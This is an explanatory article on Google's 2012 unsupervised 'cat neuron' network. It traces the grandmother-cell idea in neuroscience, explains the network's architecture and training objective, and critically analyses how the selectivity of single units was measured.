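# The 2012 "cat neuron": cat, face and body units in Google's unsupervised network, and whether they were grandmother cells

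## What Google reported in 2012, and the idea of a grandmother cell

The "cat neuron" is the popular name for one computing element in an artificial neural network that researchers at Google and Stanford University described in 2012. The network had about one billion adjustable connections. It was trained for three days on a thousand machines, using ten million still images, each from a different YouTube video and none labelled with its content. The researchers then tested the network's elements one at a time. They found one that responded more strongly to human faces than to other pictures, another that did the same for cat faces and a third for human bodies. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took this as evidence that a network can form detectors for whole classes of object without anyone naming those classes. They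 also linked the result to an old and much-mocked idea from neuroscience, the grandmother cell, which is a single nerve cell dedicated to one familiar person or thing.

The paper has eight authors. Quoc Le and Andrew Ng listed Stanford addresses, and the other six, including Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, listed Google ones. The first version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in December 2011, and the team presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Edinburgh in June 2012. Later critics often cite a 2013 version, published under Le's name at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference.

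### Units, features and detectors

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A unit is a computing element that takes in some of those numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), combines the results and puts out a single number, its activation. Every image gives every unit some activation, high or low. Le and colleagues call their units "neurons", a common term that can cause confusion in a discussion that also covers real nerve cells. The network has nine layers of units. The first works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the activations of the one before. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the network closer to some goal.

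In supervised learning, a person labels each image "face" or "no face", and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. Without labels, the training goal has to come from the images themselves. *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) defines the aim of unsupervised learning as representing structure in the input, often with features that can later be used as input for a classification task.

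A feature is a property of the image that a unit's activation tracks, such as a boundary between dark and light at a certain angle in the upper left corner. A feature becomes a detector when someone chooses a threshold and counts every image that pushes the activation above it as containing the thing they are looking for. Any unit can be used this way to detect anything, though perhaps very badly, so a claim to have found a "cat detector" means little without a score. The best cat unit in the Google network classified about 75 per cent of its test images correctly, while answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8 per cent.

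### A joke about mothers

The phrase "grandmother cell" began as a joke in a lecture. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traced it to Jerry Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who told his students about a great but unknown neurosurgeon in the Urals, Akakhi Akakhievitch. In the story, Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removes all of these neurons from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. When Portnoy wakes, he remembers a red dress that moved around the house and blintzes on Thursday nights, but not who wore the dress or did the cooking. He still understands what a mother is but can't remember his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

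Gross gives two dates for the story, 1967 in his abstract and about 1969 in his text. Roth's novel came out in 1969, so the later date fits better. The wording comes from a letter Lettvin wrote to the physiologist Horace Barlow in 1995, about 25 years after the lecture.

In the joke, Portnoy's mother occupies thousands of cells. Gross's definition also allows for many grandmother cells with identical responses, so the death of one or two need not erase the grandmother, but each cell must respond to her and to nothing else. At the other extreme, Gross places ensemble coding, in which one cell responds to wrinkles, another to white hair, and a third to several different old women, and only the pattern across the whole group identifies a particular grandmother. The surgeon in the joke records what the cells respond to, then removes them to find out what Portnoy can no longer do. Removing cells,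 which researchers call ablation, can show that an ability depends on them, which recording alone cannot.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed much the same thing. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), Konorski predicted single "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions, animate objects and places. He expected the neurons for each kind of thing to be grouped in a "gnostic field", and damage to a field to leave a patient unable to recognise that kind of thing. He started from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more specific patterns while tolerating more variation in where the pattern falls. Konorski extended that series well past the last stage anyone had recorded. He also drew on evidence from monkeys that could no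 longer tell objects apart after damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain, and from human patients who could no longer recognise faces. Brain imaging later found specialised areas that resemble many of those he predicted.

Lettvin's term spread, mostly as ridicule, while Konorski's stayed obscure. By 1972 Barlow could attack the idea in print without defining it. He objected that one cell could not represent all the dimensions of a percept, and he proposed small groups of "cardinal" cells instead. The name played on the single "pontifical" cell to which William James had attached consciousness in 1890. Textbooks used the grandmother cell as a straw man to contrast with ensemble coding. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted such a cell existed but had "no good alternative to offer". Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, quotes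 the passage as typical of the time.

Barwich herself complains that nobody settled what "grandmother cell" meant. It was unclear whether the cell would respond to a voice or a smell as well as a face, and whether it would still respond to the grandmother as she aged. Most importantly, nobody specified whether it stood for one particular grandmother or for grandmothers in general.

Whether a cat unit could be a grandmother cell depends on the definition. By the strict criterion that Gross describes, the cell must respond to only one face, across changes of size, orientation and colour. A unit that responds to cat faces in general fails this test because it doesn't single out one particular cat. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that a category such as "animals" or "houses" is also a complex concept, so a cell that responds to a whole category counts.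 By that definition, a cat unit is at least a candidate. Roy also reports that Barlow, who had criticised the idea in 1972, was claiming by 2009 that grandmother cells exist and that researchers can record from them reliably. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended them too, while David Plaut, James McClelland and Rodrigo Quian Quiroga argued strongly against them. When the Google team used the term, it was therefore no longer only a joke, but it still had no agreed meaning.

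### Hands, faces and Jennifer Aniston

Le and colleagues cite two experiments to support the possibility that the brain contains such cells. The older one appears in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (1984), by Desimone, Albright, Gross and colleagues. They recorded from 151 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of three anaesthetised macaques while moving bars, edges and 14 solid objects past the animals' eyes. The objects included a plastic head, a plastic hand, a banana, a coiled snake, a spider and several brushes. Of the 151 cells, 110 responded well enough to study. Forty-four of those responded much the same to everything, and most of the other 66 had preferences for shape, colour or texture, or preferences that the experimenters could not work out. Only five appeared selective for a specific kind of object, two for hands and three for faces.

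These few cells were highly selective. One of the hand cells responded to human and monkey hands at any angle and over a fourfold range of sizes, but stopped responding when the experimenters filled in the gaps between the fingers. To find more face cells, the group recorded from a small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the temporal lobe where earlier studies had reported them. There, 17 of 50 cells responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to the other objects. Removing the eyes or the snout weakened the response, and rearranging the features almost eliminated it, so the cells were not just responding to a patch of colour or a line of a certain length.

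But all 20 face cells responded to every face the group tried, human or monkey. They are evidence for cells that prefer a category, but not for a cell per individual. Desimone and colleagues concluded that most cells in the region are not "detectors" for complex objects. Gross later added that face cells respond to different aspects of a face, which suggests to him that they work together to identify a particular face.

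The second experiment comes much closer to Lettvin's story. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and has more to do with memory than with sight. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The team noted which pictures set off a response and, in a later session, showed three to eight different views of each subject that had done so.

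The team recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and 650 from clusters of neurons whose signals it could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently across different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly or not at all for the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman (though not to other people in the costume) and to the written words "Halle Berry". A face and a written name share no visual features, so the neuron must have been responding to something closer to Berry's identity.

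Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for declining to claim that a single neuron codes for a single thing. First, eight of the 51 consistent signals responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Second, a half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what a person might recognise. Third, a person knows many thousands of people, places and things. If each neuron stood for exactly one of them, a set of fewer than a hundred pictures would be very unlikely to include it, yet the team kept finding neurons that responded. Each neuron therefore probably responds to several things, most of which were not among the pictures.

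Le and colleagues cite both studies cautiously, writing that the evidence "suggests the possibility" of neurons that are highly selective for categories such as faces or hands, and "perhaps even" for specific people.

### Edges, blobs and one earlier face detector

By 2011, unsupervised learning had provided little precedent for the network itself. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown that a system that must describe natural images with only a few active features at a time learns features that look like short, slanted edges, much like the patterns that cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to. Later methods included autoencoders, restricted Boltzmann machines and K-means clustering, but according to Le and colleagues, most had still produced only detectors for "edges" or "blobs". Edge detectors are useful, but they cannot distinguish a cat from a table, because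 both have edges.

One apparent exception came in 2009, when Honglak Lee, Ng and two co-workers trained a layered network on pictures of faces and obtained a face detector without labelling any images. Le and colleagues call the result interesting but note that the training pictures all belonged to one category, looked much alike, and showed aligned faces. Selecting only pictures of faces had already given the network much of the information that labels would have provided. Random YouTube frames don't give that help, because faces appear in them at any size, angle and position, and some frames contain no face.

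Le and colleagues suspected that earlier networks had learned few high-level features partly because the networks and their training images were too small. Training was slow, so researchers had reduced the size of both, typically using images of 32 by 32 pixels, and this may have kept face detectors from forming. The Google team used images of 200 by 200 pixels and a network they said was more than ten times the size of other large networks in the literature.

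The researchers asked whether a face detector can be learned from unlabelled images alone. This would be useful in practice because labels are expensive, but they gave more weight to another consequence: it would show that a system could learn the specificity of a "grandmother neuron" from unlabelled data. They drew a comparison with infants: if the network succeeded, then simply seeing a lot of faces might, at least in theory, be enough for a baby to start grouping them together, with no teacher or reward involved. This claim is modest, because a network that learned without labels would show that they are not strictly necessary for the grouping, but not how infants actually do it.

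## How the network learned without labels

The training set consisted of 200-by-200-pixel colour stills, one from each YouTube video. Taking a single frame per video kept out near-duplicates, but it also meant that the network could learn nothing from motion. Successive frames show the same cat from slightly different angles, and a learning system could use that continuity to work out which views belong together. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, a post on Google's company blog, Dean and Ng (2012) described the experiment as showing the network "YouTube video for a week", but they also made clear that the input consisted of stills.

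To estimate how common faces were, the team cut 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels from the stills and ran a face detector from OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, on them. The detector found a face in fewer than 3 per cent of the patches. The share of stills with a face may well be higher, since nine such patches fit into one still without overlapping and a large face would not fit into a patch. The team gave no comparable figure for cats. The conference version of *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* says only that body parts and pets were the most common objects in the data.

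Before training, the team also "whitened" the images. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, and whitening transforms the pixel values to remove this kind of correlation. The less predictable structure, such as edges, remains.

### Filter, pool, normalise

Each image passes through three stages of the same design, and each stage has three layers, which makes the nine layers of the network.

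The first layer of a stage filters. Each of its units covers a window of 18 by 18 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that comes to 972 numbers, and the unit multiplies each by a weight of its own and adds up the products:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉₇₂x₉₇₂

If the weights are positive on the left half of the window and negative on the right, h is large when the window contains a vertical boundary between light and dark, and close to zero when it is evenly grey. The network has eight "maps" of such units, each covering the whole image, so every position has eight different filters.

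The second layer pools. Each of its units takes a block of 5 by 5 neighbouring filter units from one map and computes the square root of the sum of their squares, which engineers call L2 pooling:

p = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₂₅²)

The lecture slides *Tera-scale deep learning* (Le 2012) illustrate the effect with two filters that respond to the same edge at two different places. When the edge is at the first place, the responses are 1 and 0, and the pool gives √(1² + 0²) = 1. When it moves to the second, the responses are 0 and 1, and the pool again gives 1. The pooled value therefore indicates that the edge is present, but not at which of the two places.

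The third layer normalises contrast, in two steps. It first subtracts from each pooled value a weighted average of the values around it, in all eight maps, with the nearest ones counting most. It then divides the result by the typical size of such differences in the same neighbourhood:

g = p − Σ G·p(neighbours)

y = g / max(0.01, √(Σ G·g(neighbours)²))

G stands for the averaging weights, and the 0.01 keeps the divisor from getting too close to zero in blank areas. Suppose a pool gives 10 where the local average is 6 and the typical difference from that average is 2. The output is (10 − 6)/2 = 2. If a sharper photograph doubles all these values, the output is (20 − 12)/4, which is still 2. A pool at 4 in the first photograph would give −1. A unit's activation in this layer therefore measures how strongly one pool responds compared with the pools around it, and it can be negative even though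 a pooled value cannot.

The second stage treats the eight maps from the first as an image with eight colours instead of three, so each of its filters has 18 × 18 × 8 = 2,592 weights. The third stage does the same with the output of the second. Filtering makes units more selective, while pooling makes them more tolerant of variation. The team compared this alternation to two earlier models of vision, the Neocognitron and HMAX, and noted that some neuroscientists think the brain has a similar arrangement.

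### One region per unit

Most image networks with local windows are convolutional, which means they apply the same filter at every position. They can therefore use what they learn about cats in one corner of the image in all the others. In the Google network, however, each filter unit had its own weights and learned only from its own window, so the network had to learn about cats separately in each part of the image. "The cat neuron" may then be the best of many units that respond to cats, each in a different place.

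Even a unit in the top layer received input from only part of the image. If neighbouring windows lay one pixel apart, each filtering layer widened the input region by 17 pixels and each pooling or normalising layer by 4, so a top unit covered 76 by 76 pixels, about a seventh of the image. The one-pixel spacing is an assumption, but it implies about 1.14 billion filter weights, close to the 1.15 billion in Le's slides. The team resized its test images to fit the area that the top units covered.

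Le, Ngiam and colleagues (2010), in *Tiled convolutional neural networks*, had already argued for giving up shared weights. In a convolutional network, a pool combines copies of one filter at neighbouring positions, so it can tolerate only shifts in position. If the neighbours have different filters, a pool can combine edges at slightly different angles and so tolerate some rotation. The network can then learn which kinds of variation to ignore, whereas a convolutional design fixes this in advance.

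Their own tests gave this idea mixed support. They trained networks without labels, fitted a simple classifier on top and measured its accuracy on labelled pictures. On NORB, a collection of objects photographed from many angles and under different lights, a network with partly unshared weights scored highest, at 96.1 per cent, after further training with labels. Among networks without that further training, they selected a convolutional one, which scored 94.5 per cent. A convolutional network was also the best of the single-stage networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The comparison isn't clean, because sharing weights saves computation and these two convolutional networks had 48 maps, more than any of the networks they were compared with. Still, it gives little reason to think that unshared weights were essential for learning good features.

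### What training minimised

Each stage of the network is an autoencoder, which means that training adjusts it to reproduce its own input. The filter responses serve as a code for the input, and a second set of weights, the decoding weights, turns the code back into an estimate of the original. For each image, the cost of a stage is

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 × Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

In this formula, x is the input written as a list of numbers, W₁ᵀx is the list of filter responses, and W₂ holds the decoding weights. The first term is the squared difference between the rebuilt input and the real one. It is small when the filter responses preserve enough information to rebuild the image. The second term adds up the outputs of all the pools, where Hⱼ marks which filter units belong to pool j and ε is a small constant. This sum is small when few pools are active, a property called sparsity.

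Neither term would be much use alone. A stage with eight maps has more filter outputs than inputs, so with only the first term it could copy the pixels straight through. With only the second term, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero, so that no pool responded to any image. Together, the two terms favour filters that can rebuild the training images while most pools respond only weakly to any one image.

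The square root makes the penalty lower for some groupings of filters than for others. Suppose that two filters respond to the same image, one with 3 and the other with 4. If they belong to one pool, the pool's output is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If they belong to separate pools, the outputs are 3 and 4, for a total of 7. With the weight of 0.1, sharing a pool reduces the penalty by 0.2 on this image. If the filters never respond to the same image, sharing a pool makes no difference, because the outputs are 3 on one image and 4 on another, for a total of 7 either way. The penalty therefore favours putting features that are active together into the same pool. The team fixed in advance which positions belonged to which pool, so training changes the filters themselves, and filters that tend to respond to the same images end up next to each other.

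Two filters in one pool add 5 to the penalty whether their responses are 5 and 0 or 3 and 4. The penalty therefore keeps the number of active pools low but doesn't favour concentrating a pool's activity in a single filter. A unit in the top layer, such as the cat unit, comes after the last pooling step, so its activation summarises the responses of a group of filter units.

The team trained all three stages together to minimize the sum of their losses. A change to the first stage could therefore lower the total by making the input to the later stages easier to rebuild. But each later stage only had to rebuild the output of the stage below it, and no term in the loss involved objects or categories.

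### From independent components to reconstruction

The formula developed from independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for filters whose responses to the data are as independent of one another as possible. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, pointed out that these responses are often far from independent in practice, and proposed using the remaining dependence to arrange the filters on a grid, with related ones close together. Applied to natural images, this method produces neighbourhoods that behave like the "complex cells" of the visual cortex, according to *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*, a summary of this research. The Google network's pools are neighbourhoods of this kind.

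Standard ICA must also stop the filters from all becoming identical or shrinking to nothing. It does this by requiring them to be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to all the others. This limits the number of features the method can learn to the number of values in the input. The rule is also slow to enforce on large images. Le, Ngiam and their co-workers had enforced it only among filters that covered the same window, but then filters in neighbouring windows were often copies of one another.

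Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced the rule with the reconstruction term. A copy of an existing filter adds nothing to the rebuilt image, so a reconstruction cost over the whole image discourages copies without forbidding them. They proved that on whitened data this cost is equivalent to a penalty for departing from orthonormality. It also saved a great deal of time. Learning six times as many features as there were input values took about an hour, where an older method took two days. (Anyone comparing the two papers should note that the adjustable weight multiplies the reconstruction term in 2011 and the sparsity term in 2012, so a small value has opposite effects.)

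The 2011 paper used the same weights for encoding and decoding. In the 2012 paper, the team let them differ for the sake of "better parallelism and better features", which left a gap in the published mathematics. With separate weights, halving every filter weight and doubling every decoding weight leaves the rebuilt image exactly the same but cuts the sparsity penalty by almost half. Repeating this brings the penalty close to its minimum without teaching the network anything. Shared weights prevent this because shrinking them spoils the reconstruction. The 2012 formula as printed contains no safeguard, so presumably the software limited the size of the weights in some other way.

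When Le, Karpenko and their co-workers applied their method to small patches of natural images, it learned edge detectors, as Olshausen and Field's method had in 1996. The training objective alone therefore does not explain how a network learns to detect cats.

### A thousand machines

The network was too large for one machine, so the team wrote a software system called DistBelief to spread it over many. Each copy of the network ran on 169 machines, each holding the weights for one part of the image. This division was practical because the units had local windows, so most needed only results from their own machine. Five copies ran at once, each on its own fifth of the data. Each copy processed 100 images at a time, calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the cost, and sent the results to "parameter servers", which held the current weights and updated them.

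The five copies did not wait for one another, so a slow machine delayed only its own copy. However, a copy often based its calculations on weights that another had already changed. Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) describe the system, DistBelief, in full in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. They acknowledge that there is "little theoretical grounding" for training networks of this type this way, but report that it worked remarkably well in practice. *Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog review, describes DistBelief as long surpassed and notes that, unlike most later systems, it could not distribute training over graphics processors.

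*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* reports that training took three days on 1,000 machines. Le's slides instead give a week on 2,000 machines and list the source of the images as "YouTube/Web". Those details better fit a later experiment, in which the team added images from ImageNet, a labelled collection, and trained for a week on 2,000 machines, so the slides may combine the two experiments.

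### What "without labels" covers

Dean and Ng wrote that nobody had ever told the network what a cat was or given it a single image labelled as a cat. This is correct as a description of training, because the training objective depends only on the images and the weights, so no information about categories could enter through it.

Although the network learned without labels, researchers had built a good deal of knowledge about images into its design. It used local windows because nearby pixels usually belong to the same thing. Pooling is based on the assumption that small changes in position or angle rarely matter, and normalisation on the assumption that changes in overall contrast rarely matter. Researchers took these ideas from the study of animal vision and from earlier engineering, and had used labelled images to decide which versions worked. Le, Ngiam and their co-workers chose among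 their networks by accuracy on labelled pictures, and the 2011 paper on reconstruction compared methods by how well a classifier performed with the learned features.

Labels probably had less influence on the exact settings in 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) explain in the paper's *Appendix* that they chose the settings to fit the available computing power and keep training time down. They also varied the window width from 12 to 20 pixels and the number of maps from 6 to 10, and measured accuracy on the labelled face test each time. Accuracy changed only slightly, so a lucky choice of these two settings is unlikely to explain the face unit.

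The images also reflect some human judgement. Random YouTube stills are much less selective than the aligned faces used to train the 2009 detector, but they are not a random sample of what a camera could record. People film cats because they like them, and they usually point the camera at the cat. A network that learns from such pictures benefits from millions of small decisions about what to film and how to frame it. This weakens the team's comparison with a baby, who has to deal with whatever is in front of it.

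After training, the researchers used labelled images to find out what individual units responded to. The top layer had about 125,000 units, on the one-pixel assumption used above, and nothing in the network marked which one responded to cats. To find the face unit, the researchers ran a labelled set of faces and other images through the network, scored every unit and picked the best. They then built similar sets for cat faces and human bodies, because they had noticed that pets and body parts were common in the training data and suspected that the network had learned them too. The three famous categories are the ones the researchers tested for, and other units may have been just as selective for things nobody looked for.

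This search did not change the network's weights, so the learning was still unsupervised, and the cat unit would have responded to cats in the same way if nobody had found it. Dean and Ng were right to put "discovered" in quotation marks when they wrote that the network had discovered what a cat looked like. The network had formed a unit that responded more strongly to cat faces than to most other images, but people needed a labelled test set to find that unit and name it.

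### Why a cat unit should form at all

The team's papers and blog post suggest several reasons why a unit might come to respond to a whole class of objects, but they give no argument that minimising the training objective must produce a cat unit, or even that it probably will. One suggested reason is the network's scale. Dean and Ng wrote that most earlier networks had between one and ten million connections. They also expected the network to learn whatever objects were common in the videos. Le, Ngiam and colleagues had credited the combination of pooling, which makes units tolerant of variation, and sparsity, which makes them selective. The team itself described how well the best unit recognised faces as surprising.

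The formula suggests a plausible explanation. By the third stage, the input consists of responses to edges and combinations of edges rather than pixels. In pictures of faces, some of these responses often occur together in much the same arrangement, such as two eyes above a nose. A filter that matches the whole arrangement can account for many of them at once, which adds less to the sparsity penalty than keeping several pools active for the separate parts. The filter also stays inactive on most images, because most patches contain no face, and this keeps the penalty low too. Different faces activate slightly different filters, and where those filters share a pool, the pool responds to all of them. The pool can ignore the differences without harming the reconstruction, because the stage rebuilds its input from the filter responses, before pooling discards any detail.

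The same reasoning would apply to anything else that recurs in a fairly fixed arrangement, such as a caption or the corner of a window. The training objective therefore makes selective units likely but doesn't determine what they will be selective for. It also doesn't favour a single unit per category. A stage could satisfy both terms of the objective with several units that each respond to some cats, some dogs and some cushions, as long as few pools are active for any one picture.

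Scale cannot be the whole explanation either. The team trained two other unsupervised methods, ordinary deep autoencoders and K-means clustering, on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and the best features from both methods were less accurate than the network's on all three categories. The effect of how common an object is in the training data is easier to isolate, because researchers can remove the object and retrain the network, as the team did with faces.

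## How selectivity was tested: the accuracy of the best single unit

Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one category than to everything else. To measure it, the team used each unit as a detector with an adjustable threshold, ignoring the activations of all other units, and scored it by the share of test images it sorted correctly.

### Twenty thresholds for every unit

The procedure in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* has four steps:

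1. Run the labelled test images through the trained network and record every unit's activation for every image.
2. Find each unit's lowest and highest activation, and place 20 equally spaced thresholds between them.
3. Work out the share of images that the unit classifies correctly at each threshold, and keep the best of the 20 results as that unit's accuracy.
4. Report the accuracy of the best unit.

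Suppose a unit's activations run from −4 to 6.5. Its thresholds are then −3.5, −3, −2.5 and so on up to 6. If the threshold at 1 sorts 73 per cent of the images correctly and the other 19 do worse, the unit's accuracy is 73 per cent.

At the highest threshold, almost every image falls below it, so the rule gives "no" nearly every time. About 35 per cent of the images in each test set belonged to the category, so a constant "no" is correct for 64.8 per cent of them. Because any unit's threshold can be set this high, a unit whose activation has nothing to do with cats still scores about 64.8 per cent on the cat test, rather than 50, and only scores above that level are informative.

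The procedure can make the score too low or too high. A few extreme activations stretch a unit's range, leaving only a handful of thresholds where the two kinds of image overlap. The best possible threshold may lie between two of them, which makes the score slightly too low. It can also be too high, because the team chose the unit and the threshold on the same images used to calculate the score, and a search through many units favours those that happened to do well on these particular images. The paper calls the images a "hold-out test set", which is correct only in the sense that the network didn't learn from them.

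The test sets were large enough to keep this second error small. The cat test had 28,409 images, so an accuracy near 75 per cent has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. If the top layer had about 125,000 units, as estimated earlier, and all of them were equally good, the luckiest would score only about one percentage point too high. A more serious limitation is that the paper reports only the best unit's score, and not the second-best unit's score or how many units came close.

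### Three sets of test images

The face test used 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of news photographs. The other 23,974 were distractors, or pictures that do not belong to the category, chosen at random from ImageNet.

*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, describes the face pictures, which show 5,749 people in 13,233 photographs with a wide range of ages, expressions and backgrounds. They built the collection to study whether two photographs show the same person, not whether a photograph shows a face. They ran a standard face detector over news photographs, removed its mistakes by hand and cropped each picture to a little over twice the width of the region the detector had marked, so the face is usually in the middle and about the same size. Because the detector works best on faces seen from the front, the collection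 has few side views and few faces seen from above or below.

The Google team had resized these pictures to fit a top unit's input region, so the face filled much of that region and a unit didn't have to detect a small face in a street scene.

For the cat test, the team combined 10,000 cat pictures with 18,409 random ImageNet pictures, so the proportion of cats was nearly the same as the proportion of faces in the face test. The cat pictures came from a collection that Zhang, Sun and Tang had assembled, mainly from Flickr, for *Cat Head Detection* (2008), which aimed to extend face detection to animals. Most of the cats face the camera or nearly do.

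The body test had 13,026 positive and 23,974 negative examples, all from a benchmark for systems that warn drivers about pedestrians. Keller, Enzweiler and Gavrila recorded the images from a vehicle driving through Aachen and describe them in *A New Benchmark for Stereo-Based Pedestrian Detection* (2011). The images are black and white and come in pairs from two cameras, but the Google team used only the left image of each pair. "Human body" in this test therefore means a pedestrian seen from a car, usually upright and at full length.

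Many of the 13,026 body images may also be near-copies of one another. Keller and his co-workers created 15,660 training samples from 3,915 pedestrians by shifting and mirroring the pictures, and the Google team may have drawn its body images from those samples.

The best face unit classified 81.7 per cent of its test images correctly, the best body unit 76.7 per cent and the best cat unit 74.8 per cent. These figures match the paper's text and one of its tables, but another table gives 74.6 per cent for cats and 76.8 for bodies. The difference for cats is 57 images out of 28,409, too few to affect the arguments below. Always answering "no" would score 64.8 per cent. An untrained copy of the network and simple image templates also beat that score, so training does not account for the units' whole margin over it.

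### What one accuracy figure leaves open

A unit can make two kinds of error. It can miss a cat, or it can respond to something else. Let p be the share of test images that show the category, h the hit rate (the share of those images that push the unit above its threshold) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of all other images that do so). The unit is right about the members above the threshold, which make up p·h of the test set, and about the non-members below it, which make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The accuracy A is the sum of the two:

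A = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The paper gives A, and the number of images gives p, but one equation can't determine both h and f. For cats, p is 10,000/28,409, or 0.352, and A is 0.748. Putting these in and rearranging gives

0.352h − 0.648f = 0.100

If the unit responds only to cats, f is 0 and h is 0.100/0.352, or about 28 per cent. If it responds to every cat, h is 1 and f is 0.252/0.648, or about 39 per cent. Every combination of h and f on the straight line between these two points gives the same accuracy, 74.8 per cent.

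The first unit would miss 7,159 of the 10,000 cats and respond to none of the distractors. The second would respond to all 10,000 cats and to 7,159 of the 18,409 distractors. The first would respond only to a particular kind of cat picture, perhaps a certain pose or coat, while the second would respond to something that cats share with more than a third of random photographs. Informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, separates the two units. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally often to cats and other things, and 1 for a unit that separates them perfectly. The first unit would have an informedness of 0.28 and the second 0.61.

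The following table gives the same calculation for all three units. The paper reports the image counts and accuracies, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column shows the case where half of a unit's errors are misses and half are false alarms, which is one of several possible splits.

| Unit | Members / distractors | Accuracy | Possible hit rate | Possible false-alarm rate | Hit and false-alarm rates if errors split evenly |
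|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 13,026 / 23,974 | 81.7% | 48–100% | 0–28% | 74% and 14% |
| Body | 13,026 / 23,974 | 76.7% | 34–100% | 0–36% | 67% and 18% |
| Cat | 10,000 / 18,409 | 74.8% | 28–100% | 0–39% | 64% and 19% |

Although the ranges are wide, they show that the face unit responded to at least 48 per cent of the faces and at most 28 per cent of the distractors. No values of h and f consistent with the published scores would make any of the three units useless or close to perfect.

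### When the category is rare

The test sets contained far more cats than most collections of pictures do, which raises the cat unit's precision, the share of images above the threshold that show a cat. At the even split, with a hit rate of 64 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent, the unit would respond to about 6,420 cats and 3,580 other images in the test set, giving a precision of 64 per cent.

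If someone ran the same unit, with the same threshold, on 10,000 new pictures of which 1 per cent showed cats, it would respond to about 64 of the 100 cats and about 1,925 (19 per cent) of the 9,900 other pictures. Only about 3 per cent of its responses would be to cats. Its accuracy would still rise to about 80 per cent, because most of the pictures would not show cats and the unit classifies those correctly more often than it detects cats, but answering "no" to every picture would be 99 per cent accurate.

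The 3 per cent figure assumes an even split. A unit that responded to 29 per cent of cats and 0.3 per cent of other images would also score about 74.8 per cent on the original test. If 1 per cent of the pictures were of cats, about half of that unit's responses would be to cats. The published accuracy is not enough to determine which case is closer to the real unit.

The training data suggest a more realistic proportion of faces. The team's face detector had found faces in fewer than 3 per cent of random patches from the YouTube stills. If 3 per cent of patches show a face and the face unit has the rates in the last column of the table, about 14 per cent of the patches it flags would show a face. This assumes that the unit responds to YouTube patches much as it does to ImageNet pictures, which nobody tested.

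Engineers who build pedestrian detectors routinely face this problem. Keller and colleagues note that an image usually contains a few pedestrians at most, while a detector may have to check thousands of regions that contain none. Their single-camera system examined 5,920 regions per image. At the even-split rate of 18 per cent, the body unit would give more than a thousand false alarms per frame. After linking detections across frames, their system gave about one false alarm every nine frames. Even so, only 39 per cent of its detections were right, because pedestrians within the range it covered were so rare. They also warn that results on ready-cut samples, like those the Google team used, don't necessarily carry over to a complete system.

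Keeping the category at 35 per cent of the test set was a sensible choice for measuring a unit, because accuracy is very insensitive to errors when a category is rare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows this with simulated units that match a concept perfectly, tested with faulty labels. When the unit was active on about half of the inputs, missing labels lowered accuracy by 0.25. When it was active on one input in a thousand, they lowered it by only 0.0005. Balanced accuracy, which gives the category and everything else equal weight, fell by 0.25 in both cases. At 35 per cent, both misses and false alarms still noticeably lower ordinary accuracy. But the score can mislead a reader who takes it as a description of how the unit behaves on pictures in general.

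### What the histograms add

The team also published histograms showing how many images produced each level of activation, with one colour for the category and another for the distractors. These contain much more information than a single accuracy figure because they show how the images are distributed on both sides of every possible threshold. A reader could estimate the hit and false-alarm rates by measuring the bars, but only roughly, because the paper doesn't print the counts.

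According to the paper, the face unit's activations tended to be above 0 for faces and below 0 for random images. After normalisation, a pool's activation is above 0 if it responds more strongly than its neighbours and below 0 if it responds less strongly, so 0 has a meaning that doesn't depend on labels. If 0 works as the threshold, the face unit's success did not depend on one that only a search with labels could have found.

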